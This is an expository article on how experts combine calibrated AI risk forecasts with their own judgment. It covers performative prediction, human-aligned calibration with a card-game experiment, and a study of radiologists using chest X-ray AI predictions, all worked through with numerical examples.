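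A forecast of what happens under current care can support opposite decisions, depending on what that care was. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor whose patient is predicted to live two months. Aggressive treatment may help if the model learned from patients who had minimal treatment, but comfort care is probably better if those patients already had the most aggressive treatment available.

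Nyberg and colleagues also simulated perfectly rational doctors choosing between two doses of chemotherapy. Doctors who were wrong only about how well the drug works learned from the model's prediction and made better choices. But some doctors who were wrong only about the doses past patients had received did worse with the model than without it, because they explained a surprising prediction by changing their correct beliefs about the drug.

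### Predicting the outcome of each action

One remedy is to predict the outcome under each available treatment. Calibration then becomes useful for decisions again. If 40% of patients with the same pair of forecasts would survive with radiotherapy and 20% would survive without it, no rule based only on those forecasts can achieve a higher average survival rate for them than giving them all radiotherapy.

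The difficulty is in getting the forecasts. Each patient's record shows what happened under one treatment only, so developers need one of two kinds of data:

- A randomised trial makes treated and untreated patients comparable, but van Geloven and colleagues note that trials are often small and have strict entry criteria.
- Ordinary medical records cover more people, but they must include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, as well as when patients started and stopped treatment.

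Medical records must also include some patients of each kind who had each treatment. The imagined centre gave everyone radiotherapy, so its records can't show that survival without it would be 20%, however many patients they cover.

*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) applied such models to the records of 4 million people in the UK. One model's estimates of the effect of blood-pressure treatment were inconsistent from one visit to the next, and another model fixed this without losing discrimination. Both models require knowledge of which risk factors cause which. They also assume that interventions with the same effect on the risk factors have the same effect on disease, so a drug and a diet that lower blood pressure equally would prevent the same number of heart attacks.

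### Testing the decisions

A trial can instead test the decisions people make with the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers or hospitals and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the others. A before-and-after comparison is less reliable because other policies may change at the same time.

Such a trial can detect harm without anyone knowing the effect of each treatment, and its result reflects what doctors do with the forecasts. But in the radiotherapy example, a trial would need about 400 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop in survival from 50% to 40%, and more if it randomised whole hospitals. The result also applies only to that model as those doctors used it, and could change if the model were retrained or the threshold changed.

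A reader commenting on Jessica Hullman's post about calibration and experts' decisions argued for trials of this kind because even a very accurate model can be useless if its prediction arrives when nobody needs it or doesn't fit into doctors' work. The reader's example of a success was a sepsis alert that, in a randomised trial, cut the median time to antibiotics from 3 hours to 2.3 and reduced deaths very slightly.

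### Forecasts that allow for people's reactions

A forecaster can also try to predict what will happen after people react to the forecast, which researchers call performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a model stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so that retraining it on that data would not change it.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people's reactions to a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to show that correct forecasts exist even when people react to them. If g(p) is the frequency of the event after a forecast of p, and g is continuous, then g(p) = p for at least one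 p. But g jumps when people act only on forecasts above a threshold, and then there may be no such p.

Perdomo proves that a forecaster can get around this by randomising, and can find suitable forecasts efficiently without knowing g. The method treats people's reactions like the arbitrary weather in the earlier calibration games. It runs an algorithm that stays calibrated against any sequence of outcomes, applying it to n people in turn and saving the version used for each person. It then makes each new forecast with one of these n versions, chosen at random. The remaining error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and the forecasts can even be multicalibrated. The method requires that the forecaster can use the forecasts on real people and observe the outcomes, and that the forecasts don't change the features they are based on, though they can change the outcomes.

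Forecasts of this kind can still be bad. In Perdomo's example, the event happens with probability p + 0.01 after a forecast p of up to 50%, and p − 0.01 after a higher forecast. Randomising between 50% and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated but gives a Brier score of about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Forecasting 0% or 100% makes the outcome nearly certain and gives a score of 0.01. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that repeated retraining can also settle on the worst model.

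A good Brier score would not ensure good treatment for the cancer patients either. The centre gives radiotherapy only to patients with forecasts above 50%, so the only calibrated forecast for fast-growing tumours is 20%, the survival rate without radiotherapy. A forecast of 51% would be wrong, since only 40% would survive, but it would get those patients treated and save 20 lives. Its Brier score would be worse, at 0.25 against 0.16 for the 20% forecast. If the centre instead gave radiotherapy to patients with forecasts below 50%, a forecast of 40% would be calibrated and the patients would get the treatment that helps them.

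The forecaster's goal therefore has to include the outcome as well as accuracy. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) shows that a single predictor can encode the best decision rule for many goals. The predictor models how outcomes depend on both the decision and the person's features, so it needs the same kind of information as predicting the outcome under each treatment.

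## An expert with private information: human-aligned calibration and the card game

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to give antibiotics to a patient who may have a bacterial infection. The decision doesn't affect the outcome being predicted, which is whether the patient has the infection. A calibrated model puts the risk at 20%. But the patient has just told the doctor that three colleagues are in hospital with the same infection, information the model lacks because it isn't in the records.

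Calibration guarantees that 20% of all patients with this forecast have the infection, but the rate could be anything among the few who also have infected colleagues. The best-response theorem doesn't help with these patients either, because it only compares rules that use the forecast alone.

### More data or better judgment

In *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, the philosopher Ned Hall (2004) distinguishes two reasons for deferring to an expert, which help describe the doctor's problem. A "database expert" knows everything relevant that you know, and more. An "analyst expert" is better than you at judging what evidence shows but may lack some of your information. You can adopt a database expert's probability as it stands, but with an analyst expert you need the probability they would give if they also had your evidence.

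Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives a formula for each kind of deference. Let P be your probabilities, P′ the forecaster's, and X whatever you know that the forecaster doesn't. Then the rules are

database expert: P(rain | the forecaster has P′) = P′(rain),

analyst expert: P(rain | the forecaster has P′) = P′(rain | X).

In Elga's example, you have been seeding the clouds to make it rain, and a forecaster who doesn't know this puts the chance of rain at 5%. However good the forecaster's judgment is, you should adopt the probability they would give if you told them about the seeding, rather than the 5%.

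The database rule is the Reflection principle. It suits the umbrella user who knows only the forecast, because X is then empty and the two rules agree. A doctor with private information needs the analyst rule, but most risk models can't supply P′(rain | X), or its medical equivalent. They accept only the inputs their developers chose and have no field for infected colleagues, so the doctor has to work out how to combine the model's number with the private information.

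### Four hundred patients

Suppose a model predicts a 40% or 60% risk of infection for each of 400 patients. Before seeing the prediction, a doctor examines each patient and records a low or high suspicion of infection.

| Model's risk | Doctor's suspicion | Patients | Infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Low | 100 | 0 |
| 40% | High | 100 | 80 |
| 60% | Low | 100 | 95 |
| 60% | High | 100 | 25 |

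The model is perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 200 patients given a 40% risk have the infection, as do 120 of the 200 given 60%. The doctor's suspicion is also slightly informative, because 105 of the 200 patients under high suspicion have the infection, compared with 95 of the other 200. If needless treatment and missed infections are equally bad, we can compare policies by counting correct decisions.

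| Whom the doctor treats | Right decisions out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 |
| Patients under high suspicion | 210 |
| Patients at 60% | 240 |
| Patients at 60%, under high suspicion, or both | 300 |
| Patients at 60% or under high suspicion, but not both | 350 |

The best-response theorem still holds, because no rule based only on the model's number gets more than 240 decisions right. But a doctor who optimally combines that number with their own suspicion, which is almost useless alone, can get another 110 right.

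The best decision rule is strange because it withholds antibiotics from patients whom both the model and the doctor rate as high-risk. The numbers are extreme, but such a pattern can arise in ordinary ways. Suppose some patients have just run up the stairs. Their fast pulse raises the model's estimate, and their flushed faces raise the doctor's suspicion. Most patients with both signs are then only out of breath, while a patient with just one is more likely to have an infection.

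### Policies that doctors are likely to follow

Would a doctor discover the policy that gets 350 right? Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, argue that a rational expert follows a monotone policy, one that never becomes less willing to act when the model's confidence or the expert's own confidence rises. If b is the model's confidence, h is the expert's, and π(h, b) is the chance that the expert acts, a monotone policy satisfies

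π(h, b) ≤ π(h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

For instance, a doctor who would treat a patient when both confidences are 70% would also treat that patient if both were 80%.

The policy that gets 350 right isn't monotone. At a model risk of 60%, it treats patients when the doctor's suspicion is low and leaves them untreated when it is high. The best monotone policy treats everyone except patients with both low model risk and low suspicion, and gets 300 right. The difference of 50 comes entirely from the last group of the first table, where the doctor treats 100 people and only 25 have the infection.

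"Rational" seems too strong for monotone behaviour, because a doctor who had the table of outcomes would be irrational to ignore it. The assumption more plausibly describes people who don't have such a table and read each number as a sign of risk. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found some evidence for this in data where people gave their confidence before and after seeing an AI's number. On average, a higher AI number moved people's confidence further up, whatever their initial confidence.

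### The impossibility theorem

The example illustrates a general result. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many situations where all of the following hold:

- the model is perfectly calibrated;
- the event is more common when the expert is more confident;
- the right action is better than the wrong one, whichever outcome occurs;
- every monotone policy does worse than the best policy.

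The proof needs only one reversal that matters for the decision. Let c be the probability at which acting and not acting are equally good:

c = harm of acting needlessly / (harm of acting needlessly + benefit of acting when needed).

For the umbrella user with losses of 0.4 and 0.6, this gives the familiar threshold of 40%. In the example here, c is 50%. Two groups can have the same model number while the true rate is above c for the group with lower expert confidence and below c for the other. At a model risk of 60%, these rates are 95% and 25%.

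A monotone policy must treat the 25% group at least as often as the 95% group, so a policy that isn't monotone does better. If the monotone policy treats the 25% group more often, swapping the two rates would improve it. If it treats both equally often, treating fewer people in the 25% group or more in the 95% group would improve it.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that this problem can remain even if the model gives the exact infection rate for every combination of recorded features. Patients with identical records can still differ in what the doctor sees, and the doctor's suspicion can vary with those differences in a way that causes the problem.

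The theorem establishes that calibration can't rule out such situations. It doesn't indicate how common they are or how much they cost. In many cases a calibrated model will work well with a monotone policy, as with these infection rates:

| | Low suspicion | High suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Model at 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Model at 60% | 40% | 80% |

This model is also calibrated if the groups are equally large. The best policy is now to treat the patients under high suspicion. It is monotone and gets 280 of 400 decisions right, compared with 240 for following the model.

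### Human alignment

The second set of rates has a property that the first lacks, which Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call human alignment. A model is perfectly aligned with an expert if the true rate of the event never falls when either confidence rises:

P(event | h, b) ≤ P(event | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

The data from the original 400 patients violate this condition twice. When the model's risk is 60%, the infection rate falls from 95% to 25% as the doctor's suspicion rises. When the doctor's suspicion is high, the rate falls from 80% to 25% as the model's risk rises. The largest alignment error is therefore 70 percentage points.

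Alignment depends on the order of the model's numbers, not their size, so a model that exaggerates every risk can still be perfectly aligned. The model in the example is perfectly calibrated but badly misaligned. Alignment also depends on the expert, so a model could be aligned with one doctor and misaligned with another who notices different things.

If the model is perfectly aligned, some monotone policy is as good as any policy based on the two confidences. There is also a version for imperfect alignment. A model is α-aligned if, after setting aside at most a share α/2 of the cases at each level of expert confidence, the true rate never falls by more than α when either confidence rises. The best monotone policy then loses at most

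α × (benefit of acting when needed + 1.5 × harm of acting needlessly).

If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the bound is 2.5α. With α = 0.02, the best monotone policy makes at most 5 more mistakes per 100 patients than the best policy overall. The bound is useful only for small alignment errors. For the original 400 patients, it exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, while the actual loss is 50 decisions in 400, or 0.125.

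### Adjusting the model to the expert

A developer can produce alignment by making the model multicalibrated, with the expert's confidence levels as the groups. That means the model must be calibrated separately among patients for whom the expert's suspicion is low and among those for whom it is high.

This is sufficient because a forecast of b then means a true rate of b at every level of expert confidence. If the forecast rises from b to b′, so does the true rate, whatever happens to the expert's confidence. If each rate can be off by up to α/2, the true rate can fall by at most α when the forecast rises or stays the same. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore get both α-alignment and calibration from multicalibration with a tolerance of α/2.

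In the example, the developer replaces the model's number with the infection rate among past patients who had the same number and the same level of suspicion.

| Doctor's suspicion | Original risk | Adjusted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 0% |
| Low | 60% | 95% |
| High | 40% | 80% |
| High | 60% | 25% |

A doctor who treats every patient with an adjusted risk of at least 50% gets 350 decisions right. This policy is monotone because a higher adjusted risk never changes the decision from treating to not treating, and the doctor's suspicion, which the adjusted risk already includes, has no further effect. When suspicion is high, the adjustment reverses the order of the model's estimates, which stretching or shrinking them could not do.

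In Hall's terms, the adjusted risk is close to what an analyst expert would say after hearing the doctor's evidence. But the doctor has reduced that evidence to "low" or "high", so the adjustment treats a suspicion based on a patient's infected colleagues the same as one based on a rash.

The theorem guarantees that a good monotone policy exists, but the doctor might still choose a bad one. Suppose the doctor still treats anyone for whom either the model's risk estimate or the doctor's own suspicion is high. The doctor then treats the patients with an adjusted risk of 25%, because the doctor's suspicion is high, and still gets only 300 decisions right. To benefit from the adjustment, the doctor has to understand that the adjusted risk already reflects their suspicion and avoid counting it twice.

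This also changes the doctor's role, because once the hospital has recorded the doctor's suspicion, a computer could apply the 50% threshold. The doctor's examination is still essential, since without it the model would get only 240 right, but it is now an input to the forecast. Alignment without multicalibration leaves the doctor more to do. In the aligned example with rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the model's forecast doesn't include the doctor's suspicion, so the doctor still has to combine the two.

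The adjustment itself is simple, because an expert reports only one confidence level per case and the groups don't overlap. The developer sorts past cases by the expert's confidence, divides each group into equally large bins by the model's number, and replaces the numbers in each bin with the observed rate. The data required grows in proportion to

number of confidence levels / (α² × bin share × share of cases at the rarest level),

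apart from a logarithmic factor. With four equally common levels, five bins at each level and a tolerance of 10 percentage points, that is on the order of 4 / (0.01 × 0.2 × 0.25) = 8,000 cases. Each one needs a confidence that an expert reported at the time, which few hospitals have on file. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect that methods designed only for alignment would need less data, since multicalibration achieves more than alignment requires.

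### Four tasks with real people

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested these ideas on other researchers' data, using 15,063 predictions by 471 people in the United States. The four tasks were to identify the period of a painting, whether an online comment was sarcastic, which city a photograph showed, and whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. People gave their confidence, saw an AI's confidence, and then gave their own again.

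The AI was almost perfectly aligned with people on the city photographs, with only one violation among the groups large enough to measure. It was least aligned on incomes, where the true rate fell by as much as 30 percentage points when confidence rose. The AI's numbers improved people's AUC on all four tasks, but people with the AI beat the AI alone only on the city photographs. On paintings, the AUC was 0.73 for people alone, 0.82 for people with the AI, and 0.87 for the AI alone.

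This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. Only one of the four tasks had good alignment, and photographs of cities differ from income records in many other ways. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez say they haven't shown that better alignment improves decisions on the same task, and that testing this would take an experiment.

### The card game

*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports that experiment, in which 703 people recruited online each played 24 rounds of a card game.

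1. The computer picks a card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards.
2. The player sees 21 cards from the pile, states how confident they are that the picked card is red, and guesses its colour.
3. The player sees the AI's probability that the card is red and can change both answers.
4. A right final guess wins a point and a wrong one loses a point. Each point is worth 12 pence at the end.

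Players were told that the AI could see the whole pile but might be inaccurate because of unknown errors. In fact, its number was about as informative as seeing 13 cards, so players had more information than the AI, though it was not always reliable.

The AI was calibrated by design. For each number it gave, there were two kinds of pile, one with more red cards than the number implied and one with correspondingly fewer. To take an example of my own, suppose the AI gives 62% for two piles of 65 cards, one with 50 red cards and the other with 30. The average is 40 red cards out of 65, or 62%, so the AI is calibrated even though its number doesn't distinguish the two piles.

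The experimenters changed the alignment by choosing which cards players saw. Three groups of about 100 players had the same AI but different samples of cards:

- **Fair cards.** Each card in the pile was equally likely to appear.
- **Exaggerated cards.** If the pile had more red than the AI's number implied, each red card was four times as likely as a black one to be drawn for display. If the pile had less red, black cards had this advantage.
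- **Misleading cards.** The advantage went the other way, so the redder of the two piles looked less red than it was.

With misleading cards, a player would see about 11 red cards out of 21 from the pile with 50 red cards, and about 15 out of 21 from the pile with 30. The AI's prediction is 62% for both piles, so the player is more confident of red when red is less likely. This is the same kind of reversal as in the 400-patient example.

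A fourth group also saw misleading cards, but the experimenters had adjusted the AI's number based on the player's stated confidence, using the method described above and data from 302 other players.

| Group | Largest alignment error | Average alignment error | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair cards | 0.06 | 0.0003 | 0.055 |
| Exaggerated cards | 0.10 | 0.0007 | 0.090 |
| Misleading cards | 0.20 | 0.0069 | 0.036 |
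| Misleading cards, adjusted AI | 0.12 | 0.0024 | 0.033 |

An alignment error is the amount by which the true chance of red falls when the player's or the AI's confidence rises. The steering worked, and the adjustment removed about two thirds of the average alignment error. Among the three groups with the unadjusted AI, the one with the worst alignment had the lowest measured calibration error. Checking calibration alone would therefore not have shown that this group's AI would be hard to use.

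### What better alignment achieved

The experimenters counted a guess as good if it named the more common colour in the pile, whichever card the computer had picked. They separated the rounds where a player's first guess was good from those where it was bad, because bad first guesses were more common in some groups than in others.

| Comparison | Change in good final guesses after a bad first guess | After a good first guess |
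|---|---|---|
| Fair or exaggerated cards, compared with misleading cards | At least +0.15 | −0.01 to −0.02 |
| Adjusted AI, compared with unadjusted AI, both with misleading cards | +0.02 | +0.02 |

Players in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to correct a bad first guess, but also slightly more likely to abandon a good one. Adjusting the AI helped by only about 2 percentage points after either a good or a bad first guess. The evidence for an improvement was strong after a good first guess, but after a bad one the odds in favour of any improvement were only about 2.6 to 1.

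The comparison that gave 15 points isn't a clean test of alignment, because the groups differed both in what the players saw and in how it related to the AI's number. For the pile with 30 red cards, a player shown misleading cards sees mostly red and the AI gives 62%, so both wrongly favour red and the AI's number can't correct the player's mistake. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found that the AI and the player disagreed in fewer kinds of situation in the misleading group, which left fewer chances to improve a guess.

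The comparison between the adjusted and unadjusted AI is cleaner, because both groups saw the same kinds of pile and samples of cards. The 2-point gain from the adjustment is also the more relevant figure for a hospital, since a developer can change a model's output but can't choose what a doctor notices. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect if more data or finer bins reduce the alignment error further, but they haven't shown this. Excluding players with unusual answers to three check questions removed 17 people from the unadjusted group and 9 from the adjusted one, and this imbalance could affect such a small difference.

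The impossibility theorem doesn't explain much of the result either. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated how well players could have done with the best monotone policy and with the best policy of any kind. The two were almost equal in every group, so hardly any of the loss came from a need for non-monotone policies. The groups' actual final guesses differed more. Alignment seems to have helped mainly by making the AI's number easier to use well, which the theory suggests but doesn't prove.

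### From cards to patients

The players were members of the public with a few minutes' practice, and the task needed no expertise. They still used their own evidence fairly well. Their first guesses had an expected accuracy of 66% to 68%, while using the cards they saw as well as possible would have given 69% to 74%. A doctor's evidence is harder to summarise than 21 cards, and it is harder to calculate what the doctor should have concluded from it.

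The adjustment also used information that real cases don't offer, the share of red cards in every pile. The experimenters averaged these shares instead of the colours of the picked cards, which gave them more reliable estimates from the same number of rounds. A hospital sees only whether each patient had the infection, so it would need more cases to adjust its model equally well.

A hospital would also have to record the doctor's confidence before showing the model's number, as in the game. Otherwise that confidence would partly reflect the model, and the adjustment would no longer measure what the doctor knows independently. This takes time in every case, even easy ones. The adjustment also assumes that "high" means about the same thing each time. If one doctor says "high" at 30% and another only at 80%, an adjustment based on both doctors' records could be wrong for both.

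The meaning of a doctor's confidence can also change after they have worked with a model. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They practised with a model that was right 94% of the time, then took a test without it. During practice, some saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Others saw recalibrated probabilities or just the model's answers.

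Only the novices who had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, and they gave fewer extreme answers than before, but their accuracy improved no more than the other groups'. If doctors' confidence shifts in the same way, an adjustment based on their earlier reports will become outdated, and the hospital will have to collect new ones. The experiment also suggests that the display that describes the model most accurately isn't always the best one for teaching people.

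### Learning when to trust the model

An expert who sees enough outcomes might learn the best policy without any adjustment. The 400-patient example has only four combinations of model risk and suspicion, so a doctor who kept a record of each would soon notice that patients with high values of both rarely have the infection. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies how long this learning takes.

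They measure the total utility a learner loses over T cases, compared with using the best policy from the start. If the expert has H levels of confidence and the model gives B different numbers, then for any learning method there is a situation where this loss is at least on the order of

√(H × B × T).

This is because each of the H × B combinations can have its own best action, and experience with one may reveal nothing about the others.

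Perfect alignment makes the problem much simpler. For each level of expert confidence, the best policy is then to act whenever the model's number is above some threshold, so the learner has only H thresholds to find. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give a simple method: at each confidence level, use the threshold that would have worked best in the cases so far. Its loss grows at most on the order of

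√(H × T × log T),

which doesn't depend on how many different numbers the model gives. If there are few confidence levels compared with the number of cases, H drops out of the bound too.

Suppose a doctor uses four confidence levels and the model gives risks in whole percentages, so there are about 400 combinations. Without alignment, the average loss per case over T cases can shrink as slowly as √(400/T). With perfect alignment, it shrinks about as fast as √(4/T), ignoring constants and the logarithm. At worst, then, reaching the same average loss without alignment would take roughly 100 times as many cases.

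Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the threshold method on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. None of the AIs was perfectly aligned, but the method still lost less than one that learned each combination separately, except on the income task. It can tolerate some misalignment because it needs only the part of the alignment condition that requires the event to become more likely as the model's number rises, at each level of the expert's confidence.

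The 400 patients don't meet even this weaker condition. Under high suspicion, the infection rate falls from 80% to 25% as the model's risk rises from 40% to 60%. The best single threshold for these 200 patients treats all of them, which is the right decision for 105. Adding the 195 correct decisions under low suspicion gives 300, so the threshold method would never improve on the best monotone policy. The slower method, which learns each combination separately, would eventually reach 350 correct decisions.

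The learner in these tests was an algorithm with a perfect memory, and people may not learn as efficiently. The method also requires the outcome of every case, whatever the expert decided. That is realistic when a doctor starts antibiotics before a laboratory test shows whether they were necessary. But a bank never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan, and a doctor often can't find out whether an untreated patient would have benefited from treatment. Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave open how much alignment helps when experts see only the results of the actions they took.

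## Radiologists given AI predictions

Unlike the players in the card game, radiologists have years of training and often know things about a patient that an image doesn't show. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, first released 2023, last revised August 2026) tested how well 227 radiologists used an AI's predictions about chest X-rays.

The X-rays came from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network from 2019 that gives a probability for each of 14 possible findings and uses only the image. Radiologists normally also see the patient's clinical history, meaning the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. A cloudy patch on the lung may be fluid, pus or blood, for example, and a persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely. The experimenters varied the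 AI's predictions and the history separately, which gave four conditions:

- the X-ray alone;
- the X-ray and the AI's predictions;
- the X-ray and the clinical history;
- all three.

For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of each finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

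Most of the radiologists (159) each read 60 different patients, 15 in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget the earlier ones. The other 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Before they began, everyone studied 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions and had to answer correctly that the AI didn't use the clinical history.

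In this experiment, "accuracy" means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital. The specialists saw each X-ray and the patient's history, and a finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. The experiment used a panel because many of these findings have no definitive test, and hospitals mostly order further tests when a radiologist already suspects something.

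### An informative AI, perhaps a miscalibrated one

The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined the AI's prediction with the radiologist's unaided probability reached 0.88, which suggests the radiologists had some information the AI lacked.

The AI's lead over the radiologists depends on whose judgments are used as the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues used the consensus of the other participants instead of the Mount Sinai panel, the AI did better than only 43% of the radiologists.

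The paper doesn't report how well calibrated the AI was. The AI's average prediction was about 31% in the largest group of readings, while the panel found the two main findings in about 15% of cases. If both figures cover the same findings, the AI's probabilities were on average about twice as high as they should have been. The radiologists' probabilities were also too high, at 23% on average. The experiment is therefore evidence about how experts use informative predictions that may not have been calibrated.

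### What the predictions and the history changed

The main measure is the gap between the probability a radiologist gives a finding and the panel's verdict, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent.

| | X-ray alone | Change with AI predictions | Change with clinical history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap from the panel's verdict | 0.226 | +0.003 | −0.009 |
| Average gap from the AI's prediction | 0.212 | −0.040 | −0.001 |
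| Seconds per patient | 154 | +6 | +8 |

The radiologists' probabilities moved noticeably towards the AI's predictions, but the predictions did not help on average. The estimated average effect has a standard error of 0.004, so an average improvement of more than about 0.005 is unlikely.

The clinical history reduced the gap by 4%, which is statistically significant but not robust. After Agarwal and colleagues calibrated the radiologists' probabilities, the improvement shrank to 0.002, with a standard error of 0.003. It also disappeared when they judged the radiologists by a consensus of participants who had seen only the X-ray. The panel, by contrast, had seen the history, so some of the benefit may come from giving radiologists the same information as the panel.

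The AI's average effect was about zero because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists who saw the AI's prediction agreed with the panel more when the predicted probability of a finding was below 20%, but less when it was in the middle of the range. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure without it and hurt the performance of those who were already confident that a finding was absent.

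The average gap is a flawed measure because it isn't a proper scoring rule. A radiologist who believes the chance is 30% and reports 30% has an expected gap of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, but could reduce it to 0.30 by reporting 0%. An uncertain AI could therefore increase the average gap just by making radiologists less sure. But Agarwal and colleagues found a similar pattern in the share of treatment decisions that disagreed with the panel, so this flaw can't be the whole explanation.

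### Counting the same film twice

More information can't hurt someone who uses it correctly, so the radiologists must have been combining the AI's predictions with their own readings incorrectly. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that radiologists give the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own and treat its prediction as independent of what they have already seen.

The second error is easiest to see in odds. Suppose 10% of patients have a finding, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a film whose appearance is six times as common among patients with the finding as among those without it. The film's likelihood ratio is therefore 6, and multiplying the odds by it gives 6 to 9, a probability of 40%.

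The AI reads the same film and also gives 40%. If it has detected nothing that the radiologist missed, the right answer is still 40%. A radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 6 again, which gives 36 to 9, or 80%.

To estimate both errors together, Agarwal and colleagues use the formula

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(radiologist's own odds).

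With correct updating, b and d are both 1, and the AI's likelihood ratio is calculated given what the radiologist already knows. The best-fitting version had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88 and used a likelihood ratio calculated without the radiologist's reading. In the example, these weights give a final probability of 53%. That is too high if the AI's prediction adds nothing to what the radiologist saw, and much too low if the AI's evidence is entirely new, in which case the correct probability is 80%.

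Underweighting the AI's evidence would not by itself make the AI harmful. A radiologist who gives their own evidence its full weight and the AI's evidence too little still adjusts their estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a perfect reasoner would also change any decision that this radiologist changes.

Ignoring the overlap can move a radiologist in the wrong direction, even if the AI is perfectly calibrated. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the finding. The film looks suspicious for 60 of them and for 90 of the other 900, so 40% of the patients with suspicious films have the finding. Suppose the AI gives 18% to 110 patients, of whom 20 have the finding:

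| Patients given 18% by the AI | With the finding | Without it | Share with the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 90 | 18% |
| Those with a suspicious film | 12 | 45 | 21% |

Taken alone, a prediction of 18% is bad news, because it is higher than the base rate of 10% and doubles the odds. A radiologist who has seen a suspicious film and treats the AI as independent would go from 40% to 57%, or to 46% with the estimated weights. But the AI usually gives a higher number when a suspicious film really does show the finding, so 18% should reassure the radiologist and bring the estimate down to 21%. (This is why the adjustment for human alignment calibrates the AI separately at each level of the expert's confidence.)

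The radiologists made this kind of mistake. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their probabilities on average, although correct updating would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what ignoring the overlap should do to them:

| Expected effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Observed change in gap | Change with correct updating |
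|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, perhaps too far | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The observed changes almost cancel out when weighted by their shares, whereas correct updating would have reduced the average gap by about 0.08, or roughly a third. Some of that reduction may come from correcting the radiologists' own overestimates, since using the correct probabilities would fix those too.

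The evidence that radiologists underweight the AI's evidence is weaker than the evidence that they ignore the overlap. The estimates of b and d use the radiologists' unaided probabilities as reported. When Agarwal and colleagues calibrated these probabilities first, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence nearly as much weight as their own. The version that ignores the overlap still fitted best.

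### Human or AI, but seldom both

If radiologists misuse the AI's predictions, a hospital might do better by not always showing them. Agarwal and colleagues look for the best rule that uses the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who sees the prediction. They assume that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and that a false alarm does half as much harm as a missed finding.

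For cloudy areas in the lungs, the best rule gives almost every case to the AI if a missed finding costs less than $100. If a missed finding is very costly, radiologists handle about half the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. An assisted radiologist does worse than the AI alone when the AI is confident that the finding is absent, and worse than an unassisted radiologist when the AI is uncertain.

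This conclusion depends on radiologists continuing to make the same errors. If they combined the evidence correctly, no case would go to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction. Even if a missed finding cost $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because a radiologist's reading wouldn't change the decision in those cases. The rest would go to radiologists who see its prediction.

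The rule may also be hard to apply. A radiologist who knows the rule can infer from being given a case that the AI was uncertain, which is information about the patient. And 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI, so the best rule for the average radiologist isn't the best for everyone. A hospital could also ask for the radiologist's unaided probability and use a formula to combine it with the AI's prediction, as in the calculation that reached an AUC of 0.88. Agarwal and colleagues warn that radiologists might then adjust the probabilities they report to get the decision they want.

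*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to beat the better of the two when people were better than the AI, and to do worse when the AI was better. The radiology result fits this pattern, since the AI was better than most of the radiologists. But people in the pooled experiments did better on average with an AI than without one, and the radiologists didn't.

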